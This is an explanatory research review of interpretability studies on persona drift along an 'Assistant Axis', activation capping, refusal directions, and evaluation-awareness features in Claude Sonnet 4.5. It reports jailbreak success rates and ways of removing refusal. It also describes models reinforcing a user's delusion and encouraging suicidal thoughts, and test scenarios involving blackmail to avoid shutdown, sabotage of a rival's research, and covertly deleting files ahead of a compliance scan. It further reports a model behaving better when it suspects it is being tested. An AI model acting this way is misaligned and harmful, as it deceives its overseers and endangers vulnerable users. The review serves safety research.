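Lu and colleagues then asked what determines a model's position on the axis. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and fitted a linear model to predict the position of the response that followed. The predictions explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next response's position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous response (R² of 0.10). They concluded that the position depends mainly on the latest user message and much less on where the model was before.

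On this account, "drift" is a slightly misleading word, because the model mostly follows the user from topic to topic. But the low R² for changes is weak evidence against a cumulative effect. If someone writes about grief for ten messages in a row, all ten responses may have similarly low projections. The small differences between them will be mostly noise, which the latest message can't predict, so R² would be low whether or not the earlier turns had their own influence. A more direct test would be to add the previous position as a predictor and see whether the prediction improved.

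The embedding of a user's message, which represents only its text, accounted for more than half of the variation in the projection. Some of that predictive power must come from distinguishing domains such as coding and therapy, since the messages came from all four. A developer could therefore learn a good deal about when a conversation is becoming risky by classifying the user's messages, without reading activations. Monitoring the axis would be worthwhile only if it added information that this classification misses, such as when two similar messages move the model to different positions.

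### From position to harmful answers

Drift is a safety problem only if it makes harm more likely. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 openings. In the second turn, it received one of 440 harmful requests. They tried every combination, about 1.2 million in all, and recorded the share of harmful answers.

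The further the first response was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful responses were very rare near the Assistant end. Position accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation between openings (the square of the correlation), and much of the rest depends on the role itself. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often.

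We would expect a moderate correlation if leaving the Assistant persona can lead to harm but doesn't always. Suppose there are 60 openings. Thirty keep the model near the Assistant, and each of these leads to harmful answers 1 percent of the time. The other 30 move it far away. Of these, 20 make the model play an angel, also with a 1 percent rate of harmful answers, and ten make it play a demon, with a 31 percent rate. The correlation between distance and harm is only 0.45, even though every dangerous opening moves the model far from the Assistant.

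A monitor would therefore miss few cases but raise many false alarms. In the example, flagging every distant opening would catch every demon, but two-thirds of the warnings would be about angels. A second measurement, perhaps along a persona vector for evil, might separate the two groups, though Lu and colleagues did not test that combination.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the low projection contributes to the harmful answer. The role prompt is still in the conversation when the harmful request arrives, so it could cause both. To test whether the projection contributes, researchers have to change it while keeping the prompt the same.

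### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues steered the models by adding multiples of the axis at a middle layer, at every token. They first tested the models' sense of identity with 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models typically play these roles while still saying they are an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to abandon that identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, unsteered Qwen named the company that developed it, while steered Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma adopted nonhuman identities more often than human ones, while Llama adopted both equally often.

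At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose, and Qwen sometimes did too. Anthropic suggests that this may be a behaviour common to role-playing in general, which appears when steering pushes a model to the far end of the axis. A model that drifts a short distance in ordinary conversation would not necessarily write this way.

The researchers also tested persona jailbreaks, in which the prompt assigns the model a harmful character. They sampled 1,100 pairs of a jailbreak prompt and a question, covering 44 categories of harm. Between 65.3 and 88.5 percent succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when the model received only the question. Steering toward the Assistant greatly reduced the rate of harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless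 answer, such as recommending a boycott when the prompt was meant to elicit suggestions of sabotage.

Steering away from the Assistant raised the success rate only slightly, which is unsurprising since most attacks already work. A more informative test would steer the model away and ask the harmful questions without any attack prompt. If drift alone causes harm, the rate of harmful answers should rise above its low baseline of 0.5 to 4.5 percent. Lu and colleagues don't report that test, so their steering results show that moving toward the Assistant protects a model under attack, but are much weaker evidence on whether moving away makes a model more harmful when it isn't under attack.

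They also didn't compare the axis with random vectors of equal strength. *Many Are My Names* (2026) addresses a related problem. The researchers steered with SAE features and measured how far the activations then moved along a similar Assistant axis. Any vector that overlaps with the axis will shift the projection somewhat, even if the vector has no further effect on the model, so they estimated this passive shift from randomly chosen features and subtracted it. Features that turned the model's text toward the Assistant or toward role-play still moved later layers along the axis. This supports using the axis to measure persona. The researchers use it only for that purpose and don't claim that it is the one true direction for the Assistant.

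### Activation capping

Constant steering acts on every response, including the ones that were already fine. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection onto the axis. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ, so the "cap" is actually a lower limit on how Assistant-like the activation can be. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the projection is 2. With τ = 3, the minimum is −1, so the formula adds v and h becomes (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3. With τ = 1, h would not change.

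They chose τ from the projections of 912,000 responses in which the models acted as themselves or as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings capped eight layers in Qwen (46 to 53 of 64) and 16 in Llama (56 to 71 of 80). They did not report capping results for Gemma.

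The threshold is at about the 25th percentile, which is also where the default Assistant's average response lies. If the Assistant's responses are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the threshold. Because the cap keeps the model at or above this level, it would alter a good deal of ordinary output as well as unusual responses. Anthropic nonetheless describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour untouched, and the individual changes may well be small.

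With these settings, harmful responses to the persona-based attacks fell by nearly 60 percent, though Anthropic put the reduction at roughly 50 percent in its summary of the work. Lu and colleagues found no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised the scores slightly. They chose the settings using the same attacks and benchmarks, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new ones. None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where holding a model close to its Assistant persona seems most likely to impair performance.

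A 60 percent reduction would lower the original attack success rates of 65.3 to 88.5 percent to about 26 to 35 percent, still far above the rate for the same kind of question without an attack. If only position on the axis mattered, returning the model to the Assistant's typical position should have brought harm close to that baseline. So the axis accounts for an important part of how these attacks work, but some of their effect must come from something else. The moderate correlation in the role experiment and the difference between angel and demon are consistent with this.

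Some evidence suggests that the choice of direction matters. Capping along the first principal component, which is similar but not identical to the Assistant Axis, was less effective at reducing harmful responses in both models. A comparison with unrelated directions would have strengthened this evidence.

### Conversations that go wrong without an attack

The experiments so far measure different parts of the path from conversation to drift to harm:

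| Experiment | Position on the axis | Harmful answers | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations in four domains | Measured | Not counted | No |
| Role prompt followed by a harmful request | Measured | Counted | No |
| Persona-based attacks | No overall figures | Counted | Yes |
| Case studies | Measured | Described one by one | Yes |

Only the case studies combine all three for organic drift, meaning drift that arises from a conversation without anyone trying to break the model's safety training. In each one, a person or a frontier model played the user, and Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping on.

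In one conversation, the user told Qwen that there was more to it than pattern matching. Qwen hedged at first. As the user kept pressing, Qwen's projection onto the Assistant Axis fell, and it began to endorse the user's belief that they were uncovering a new kind of mind. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen told the user they were not losing touch with reality. With capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion.

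Two other conversations involved users in emotional distress. Qwen presented itself as one user's permanent companion, supported their withdrawal from other people and missed a possible allusion to suicide. Llama claimed a special relationship with another user and eventually encouraged their suicidal thoughts. The projection fell gradually in both conversations. With capping, both models still offered support but also suggested contacting other people, and Llama recognised the second user's messages as signs of serious distress.

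In a fourth case, the model returned towards its default character after an attack. The first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the projection dropped at once. It fell further when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for practical explanations. After several such explanations, the projection was back in the Assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. It had complied with the earlier harmful requests every time. This fits the finding that the model's position on the axis depends on the latest message. But Qwen still complied in the other half of the reruns, so a projection in the Assistant's range did not guarantee that it would behave like the Assistant.

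With capping, the initial drop in that conversation disappeared. The higher reading reflects a change in the text that Qwen produced. The researchers read the projection at the middle layer, before the capped layers, so the cap can't alter the reading directly. It can only change what the model writes, and the new words then affect the reading as they pass through the early layers.

The case studies show that capping can prevent serious harm in a conversation with no attack in it, but not how often it would. Lu and colleagues picked conversations that had gone badly, and any change to the model's responses might have improved some of them. In the replays, the user's later messages were also replies to the original model, so a user who grows more isolated in the transcript does so even if the capped model has just given good advice. A real user might have calmed down, argued with the model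 or left. To find out how much harm capping prevents in organic conversations, researchers would need to run many new ones with and without it, let the user respond to what the model wrote, and count the harmful replies.

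## Does the direction that controls refusal predict which requests a model refuses?

Refusal is easier to judge than drift out of character, and it provides some of the strongest evidence that a single direction can control a model's behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that removing one direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in 13 open chat models, and that adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Researchers later tested, mostly on other models, whether such a direction also predicts refusals. Readings taken just before the reply predict refusals, though with many errors, even when the requests being compared are all harmful or all harmless. Readings taken at the end of the user's request mostly reflect how harmful the request looks.

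### Removing and adding the direction

The 13 models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. Arditi and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They took the activations from the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's message and the model's reply, where the model has processed the whole request but hasn't generated any of its reply. They then kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. Choosing the direction for its effect on behaviour doesn't guarantee that it predicts refusals well.

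Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate and led to unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse everyday instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Removal hardly changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so it doesn't reduce refusals by damaging the model in general. But accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, subjects close to those that models refuse.

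Removing the direction was much less effective in some settings. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, Qwen 14B complied with 84.3 percent after removal, but Llama-2 70B complied with only 4.4 percent. The Llama-2 models have a default system prompt with explicit safety guidelines. Without that prompt, the 70B model complied with 62.9 percent. A model can apparently still avoid harmful answers when this direction is missing, at least if its system prompt contains safety guidelines.

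### Why harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart

Arditi and colleagues also measured the direction in Qwen 1.8B without steering the model. They computed the cosine similarity between the direction and the last token's activation for 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses and 128 harmless ones that it answers. The similarity was very high for the harmful instructions and far lower for the harmless ones. But the refused instructions were exactly the harmful ones, so any measure of how harmful a request sounds would have given the same result.

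As with persona vectors under different system prompts, a difference between groups can pass for a prediction within them, even when some requests break the pattern. Take a model that refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones, and a score that is always higher for harmful requests but otherwise random. Comparing each refused request with each answered one gives 10,000 pairs:

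- In 8,100 pairs, the refused request is harmful and the answered one is harmless. The score ranks all of these correctly.
- In 1,800 pairs, both requests are harmful or both are harmless. The score ranks half of these correctly, by chance.
- In 100 pairs, the refused request is harmless and the answered one is harmful. The score ranks all of these wrongly.

The score's AUC for refusal is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. But among harmful requests alone its AUC is 0.5, because the score contains no information about which of them the model will refuse.

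Wording alone is usually enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared scores based on activations with a classifier based only on which words and word pairs a prompt contains. On prompts from the same sources as the training data, the activation scores separated the two groups with an AUC of at least 0.998, and the word-based classifier reached 0.96 to 0.98.

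Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, likewise found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the projections of harmful requests the model refused barely overlapped with those of benign requests it answered. They also trained probes to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones, which were highly accurate from the first layer. The researchers warn that the probes in early layers may have picked up differences in wording between datasets.

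To show that a direction predicts refusal, researchers have to hold harm fixed and let refusal vary. Arditi and colleagues ran one small test of this kind in the original study. They added an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to prevent refusal, to harmful instructions. Similarity to the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The requests were equally harmful with either kind of suffix, so the drop is hard to explain if the direction only measures harm. But the researchers tested one suffix in one model, and they reported average similarities, not how well similarity predicts the response to each request.

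### Over-refusal and answered harmful requests

Even without an attack, models refuse some harmless requests (over-refusal) and answer some harmful ones. These mistakes can help distinguish a direction that tracks harm from one that tracks the decision to refuse. If the direction tracks harm, over-refused requests should have low projections onto it and answered harmful requests should have high ones. If it tracks the decision to refuse, the pattern should be reversed.

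Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found both patterns in each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, but at different tokens. They measured whether an activation was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for answered harmless ones. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless average. At the last template token, just before the reply, the result was reversed, though in Llama 2 only in the later layers.

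This explains how a model can refuse a request that it seems to represent as harmless. It also implies that the original direction should track refusal more than harm, because it comes from the template tokens. However, the results are averages over groups of requests, so they don't show how often the reading is right about a single request, which a developer would need to know.

Mishra and colleagues tested this in 15 open models. Each model refused between 198 and 340 of the 410 harmful prompts and between 23 and 123 of the 638 harmless ones. The main test used Latent Guard, a score from Zhao and colleagues that compares an activation with the two group averages. Mishra and colleagues calculated how well this score predicted each model's refusals among the harmful prompts and, separately, among the harmless ones.

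Almost any model is likely to refuse certain prompts, so a score can predict refusals without reflecting anything specific to the model it comes from. The word-based classifier, which has no access to the model, predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.62 among harmful prompts and 0.58 among harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison only between prompts that the same share of other models had refused. The table gives the median AUC over the 15 models.

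| Where the score was read | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts, equally often refused by other models | Harmless prompts, equally often refused by other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Just before the reply | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The readings just before the reply clearly predicted refusal, including over-refusal. Even in the stricter comparison, they predicted it better than chance in 14 of the 15 models. In that same comparison, readings at the end of the request were clearly better than chance in only 6 models.

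Mishra and colleagues also tested pairs of models on the prompts that one model refused and the other answered, calculating how well each model's score predicted its own refusals. If both scores depended only on the prompt, the two AUCs would average exactly 0.5, because anything that raised one would lower the other by the same amount. Converted to this average, their median result was 0.52 at the end of the request and about 0.62 just before the reply.

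These figures are for Latent Guard, but the team also ran the disagreement test on actual refusal directions, including one made with Arditi and colleagues' method. A second set of prompts reworded existing requests to disguise harmful ones or make harmless ones sound alarming. On these prompts, the refusal directions averaged 0.72 to 0.74 when measured just before the reply. So a direction of the original kind predicts which of two models will refuse a request, though it is wrong in about a quarter of comparisons between refused and answered prompts.

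That accuracy is partly to be expected, because the last activation before the reply determines the first word and so must contain some information about whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues also calculated the probability that the reply would begin with a typical refusal word. In the disagreement test on the reworded prompts, this probability scored about 0.75 on average, slightly better than the refusal directions. A developer who only wants to predict refusals could therefore do about as well by using the model's next-word probabilities.

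Llama 3 8B is the only model in both this study and the original one. For the other 12 models in which Arditi and colleagues showed that the direction controls refusal, there appears to be no published AUC for predicting refusals within the harmful or the harmless group. Given the later results, the direction probably predicts refusals in those models too, but how well is unknown.

The refusal labels add further uncertainty, because Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had labelled as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a study of refusal in reasoning models, found a similar problem. On 50 hand-labelled responses, phrase matching correctly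 identified every non-refusal but only 36 percent of the refusals. Some of the direction's apparent errors may therefore be labelling errors, in which case the AUCs understate how well it works.

### More than one refusal direction

Over-refusals also give reason to doubt that all refusals follow the same direction. Maskey and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks with sensitive content, such as translating a dangerous-sounding question into French. They computed an over-refusal direction from the difference between the harmless requests the model refused and those it answered. Its cosine similarity to the usual refusal direction was 0.41 at layer 17. The over-refusal direction also varied from task to task. Refused translation requests lay closer to answered ones than to refused harmful requests.

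This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that over-refused requests resemble refused harmful ones just before the reply. The similarity of 0.41 suggests that the conflict is only partial. If d is the distance between the averages for refused and answered harmless requests, the difference between their average projections onto the usual refusal direction r is

(mean(h when refused) − mean(h when answered)) · r = 0.41d

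Over-refused requests therefore lie further along r on average than answered requests, although most of the difference between the two groups lies in other directions. Part of the shift along r may come from sensitive words, which are less common in the answered requests. This would explain why removing r reduced over-refusal, but reduced refusals of harmful requests more.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of refusals in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. A model may decline a request because the request is harmful, is too vague or assumes that the model has a body, or because the model lacks the ability to do it. The team used datasets covering such cases to build 11 directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

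Steering along these different directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and the model had already refused half of each kind. With enough steering, nearly all the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. For example, the direction for questions that treat the model as human made Gemma refuse 100 percent of harmful prompts and 97 percent of harmless ones. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which did not raise the refusal rate above 50 percent for either kind of prompt. Random SAE features had much weaker effects than refusal-related ones.

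Steering did change the style of the refusal. The direction for questions that treat the model as human made the model stress that it is not human, and the direction for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Directions from safety datasets made it mention harm, illegality or moral objections.

The SAE analysis suggests why such different directions have similar effects. Some features were active in many kinds of refusal and others in only one or a few, so each direction seems to combine shared features with some specific to a type of refusal. When Joad and colleagues removed single directions, the effect often did not carry over to other kinds of refusal. Removing a general safety direction turned at most 14.1 percent of a mixed set of refusals into answers, while removing a direction drawn from all 11 categories turned 69.5 to 87.1 percent, depending on the model. One direction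 can suppress many kinds of refusal, but a direction taken from one kind may not work on the others, which limits the original claim of a single direction.

The choice of refusals therefore also matters for monitoring, because a direction built from harmful requests could miss refusals that have another cause. One alternative is to start from the model's behaviour. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of over-refusal triggered by emotional language, trained a probe to distinguish refused requests from answered ones and took the refusal direction from the layer where the probe worked best.

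### Perceived harm, the decision to refuse, or the wording

A direction could make a model refuse in at least three ways: by making the request seem harmful, by representing the decision to refuse, or by making the words of a refusal more likely. Arditi and colleagues did not establish which of these applies to their direction, but noted that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

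The steered model wrote that yoga was dangerous, which is consistent with the direction representing perceived harm. But a model that has begun to refuse will probably give a typical reason for refusing, whether or not it represents the request as harmful. To distinguish these explanations, Zhao and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. They compared its effects with those of a refusal direction taken from the last template token. Both directions made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, and refusal rates reached 94 percent with the harmfulness direction and 100 percent with the refusal direction. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective.

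They then changed the question so that the model had to answer "Certainly" if a described request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, it normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction began to flip the answer to "Certainly", as one would expect if the request now seemed harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

The test makes it unlikely that the refusal direction works mainly by changing how harmful a request seems. It is less clear that the direction represents a decision to refuse. "No" is a correct answer here, but it might also begin a refusal, and steering against the direction tended to produce "Certainly". A direction that favours negative replies would give the same result. Joad and colleagues also found that different directions produce different styles of refusal, which suggests that such directions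 partly represent wording.

Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. On the reworded prompts, Mishra and colleagues set the thresholds so that each score flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Latent Guard, read just before the reply, flagged 18 percent of the harmful prompts that the model had supposedly answered, while a score based on the probability that the reply starts with a refusal word flagged 6 percent. Since many of the supposed answers in the audit were hedged or sanitised, the activation probably reflects a general reluctance to help, which may appear later in the reply or in different words from a standard refusal. Readings just before the reply also predict refusals among equally harmful prompts, so the decision to refuse is the best of the three explanations for them.

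Perceived harm better explains the reading at the end of the request, but the evidence that models represent harm in any deep sense is weaker than Zhao and colleagues suggested. They found that their monitor matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. But on the reworded prompts, Mishra and colleagues found that the monitor separated harmful from harmless with a median AUC of only 0.62, below a word-based classifier with more training data (0.75) and Llama Guard 3 (0.811). Probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind did better, at about 0.81, but so did a classifier that used only a general-purpose representation of the prompt's text. The end-of-request reading may therefore reflect little more than what the words suggest.

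Both places to read Latent Guard have drawbacks for a developer who wants to catch harmful requests that the model would answer. In the same comparison, the models refused a median of 32 percent of the harmful prompts, while Latent Guard caught 44 percent when read just before the reply and 23 percent when read at the end of the request. The reading just before the reply catches more, but it tracks whether the model will refuse, and some of its advantage comes from refusals that phrase matching missed. If a jailbreak makes the model fully compliant, that reading should fall along with the refusal.

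Fine-tuning may cause the reverse problem, where a model complies with a request despite a high refusal reading. Zhao and colleagues trained models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until the models began to accept new harmful requests. The harmfulness reading hardly changed, which is useful for monitoring harm, but they report similar results for the refusal representation, even though the models now refused less.

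### When the model reasons before it answers

All of these readings are taken before the model writes anything, which suits chat models that usually refuse or comply in their first few words. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, and the decision can depend on what they write there. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, they sampled five chains of thought and five final answers from each chain. For some prompts, the model refused after one chain of thought and complied after another, but its answers from the same chain were consistent.

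In a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence of the reasoning sometimes determined whether the model complied. On one request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 over 15 runs when that sentence presented the request as a problem the model was trying to work out, and 0 when it said that someone was asking for this information. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with explicit safety training, the decision formed more gradually.

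A reading at the end of the prompt can't distinguish between these runs, so predicting their outcomes would require readings taken while the model reasons. Yamaguchi and colleagues built refusal directions from prompts the models had consistently refused or answered, using activations from either the end of the prompt or the chain of thought. Removing these directions increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models, and typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent. Refusal in these models seems harder to separate from their other abilities.

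## Did evaluation-awareness features explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in safety tests?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic investigated this possibility before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its *System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing, describes how researchers looked for internal features that became more active on safety tests during training. They suppressed those features to see whether the model would behave worse, and also checked whether the features predicted its behaviour without suppression. Suppression made the model misbehave in some tests that it had passed perfectly, so recognising tests probably explains part of its good behaviour. But without suppression the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly, and in one set of tests suppressing them led to no misbehaviour.

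### A model that noticed the tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that someone seemed to be testing it, which researchers call verbalized evaluation awareness. Anthropic saw such remarks, or refusals on those grounds, in about 13 percent of conversations with an automated auditor, a second model that sets up scenarios and plays the user. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version and found them in 16.6 percent of its scenarios, compared with 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the model directly whether a situation was a test, it did no better than its predecessors. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been able to recognise tests since early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that further training made this recognition more prominent.

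The model also behaved unusually well. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts from tests in which a model can, for example, blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice, whereas earlier Claude models had consistently crossed ethical boundaries in these settings. Apollo Research, a nonprofit, tested an early version and found that in at least some cases the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo could not rule out that this suspicion partly explained the low deception rates it measured.

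Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test and judging it by the rest works only if the model always mentions a test when it suspects one. The researchers therefore wanted to know whether unspoken awareness also affected the model's behaviour, and what the model would do without it.

### Features that rose during training

Anthropic's team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training. They confirmed that the SAE reconstructed the activations of other snapshots about as well as those of the one it was trained on, then used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. Several of their datasets contained honeypots, which are scenarios constructed to give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In the main set, which they called synthetic honeypots, the model played an AI agent with access to tools and company emails. They used ordinary chat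 questions and pretraining documents as controls.

The team ranked the features on each dataset by how much their average activation had risen. Four features in the top ten on misalignment tests suggested that the model was treating the scenarios as artificial.

| Feature | What it responds to or promotes | Rank among the features that rose most |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | False statements and invented terms; promotes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" | 1st on synthetic honeypots and research sabotage, 3rd on financial crimes, 5th on blackmail |
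| Machine-generated text | Boilerplate, synthetic or nonsensical text | 1st on blackmail, 8th on research sabotage, 9th on synthetic honeypots |
| Rationalism and AI safety | Discussions of AI safety and of the online Rationalist community | 2nd on blackmail, 9th on financial crimes |
| Fictional content and entities | Promotes "fictional" | 7th on blackmail |

In general, features hardly changed on the pretraining documents. On the chat questions, the features that rose most represented conversational format. The four features therefore didn't rise simply because all activations had grown.

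On most of the misalignment tests, the team averaged feature activations over both the prompt and the model's response. The final model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, so a feature that responds to such remarks would have risen even if nothing had changed in how the model read the prompt. On the synthetic honeypots, the team therefore measured the features on the prompts alone. Both snapshots of the model were processing the same words and had not yet written anything, so the increase must come from a change in how the model represents the scenario.

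The cause of that change is less clear. The synthetic honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise this particular kind of scenario. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of comments by a researcher who has also steered models against evaluation awareness, argues that developers should not train on synthetic honeypots if they also use them for testing.

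The second-largest increase on the same prompts was in a feature for refusals and cautious language, and the top ten also included features for harmful "how to" requests and prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in a text). These increases suggest a simpler explanation, that the model became better at recognising harmful situations whether or not they were tests. The team did not suppress these features, so its experiments can't show whether they matter more than the four in the table. One of the features that fell most on honeypots responds to mystical and often harmful AI characters, and another responds to jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took the decline in both as a sign of genuine improvement.

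The team also looked for unspoken awareness in the scores (logits) from which the model picks each next token. They exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier model:

amplified logits = new logits + α (new logits − old logits)

Suppose the word that would begin a remark about testing has a logit of 1 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 3 in Sonnet 4.5. With α = 1, its amplified logit is 5. Amplification made remarks about testing more frequent and often brought them earlier in the response. In one scenario, an agent learned that the company's board was considering splitting it into separate modules. Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation without mentioning a test, but the amplified model said the scenario was designed to pressure it. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was already closer to making such a remark than Claude Sonnet 4 was. But amplification can't distinguish greater awareness of being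 tested from greater willingness to mention it.

### Suppressing the features

To test whether awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic's team steered the model away from 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, namely the four in the table and six others for concepts such as fantasy, imagination, and living in a simulation or dream. The other four were contrastive vectors, each the difference between the activations at the last token of two short prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The other pairs contrasted a hypothetical situation with the current one, and an AI undergoing testing with one in ordinary use. The team subtracted a multiple of the vector at every token, choosing the multiple by hand and looking for the largest effects that left the text coherent.

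The experiment used 100 synthetic honeypot prompts, with one response to each, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in over 80 percent of its responses and took no misaligned action in any of them. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors significantly reduced these remarks. The highest rate of misaligned actions under suppression was 8 to 9 percent, and for most vectors the rate was either zero or 1 to 5 percent. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11 percent of the prompts.

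As a control, the team suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This also reduced the remarks about testing, though by less, so the drop in remarks is partly a general effect of disturbing the model. None of the ten caused misaligned actions when suppressed, so that effect is more specific to the chosen features.

Anthropic gave all SAE features, random and chosen, vectors of the same length, but did not adjust the contrastive vectors to match. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement of research strategy by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, identifies a contrastive vector as the best of the methods Anthropic tried. The random features are therefore a fair comparison for the chosen SAE features, but they don't show what effect a random vector as long as that contrastive vector would have had.

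The test also used only 100 prompts, so eight misaligned actions are compatible with an underlying rate of roughly 4 to 15 percent. Eight was the highest of 14 results, so it was probably partly due to luck. Anthropic stressed that even the worst result was below Claude Sonnet 4's rate. But the difference was only two or three prompts, so the steered model may not have been any better aligned than Claude Sonnet 4.

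The misalignment rate of roughly 8 percent for the steered Sonnet 4.5 depends on the choice of vector. Several vectors that also reduced remarks about testing produced no misaligned actions. It is also unknown whether the steered model behaves as Sonnet 4.5 would if it believed the scenario was real. A Google DeepMind document therefore gives the figure too much weight when it summarises the experiment as revealing that Sonnet 4.5 was misaligned at that rate. The same document describes the difficulty of telling an effect of evaluation awareness from a side effect of the steering.

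One pair of transcripts suggests that awareness of being tested can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. In the scenario, an AI agent has shared a company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to uncover this, but a maintenance window would let the agent delete the files without leaving a record. Without the intervention, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete anything and did not say it suspected a test. When the team suppressed the vector that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, the model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

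### Results on other tests

The effect varied greatly between sets of tests. The table shows the results for the final model.

| Test | Remarks about testing, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few percent at most |
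| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In the research-sabotage tests, the model has an opportunity to sabotage a competing AI's research. Claude Sonnet 4 did so, or took some other misaligned action, in over 40 percent of cases. Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested every time. Under steering meant to suppress this awareness, it took misaligned actions on only one or a few of the 50 prompts. Suppression should have had its largest effect here if awareness were the main reason for the model's good behaviour, so either the model had other reasons to behave well or the steering left much of its awareness in place. Anthropic regarded these results as a sign that the model was fairly well aligned and not just good at recognising tests.

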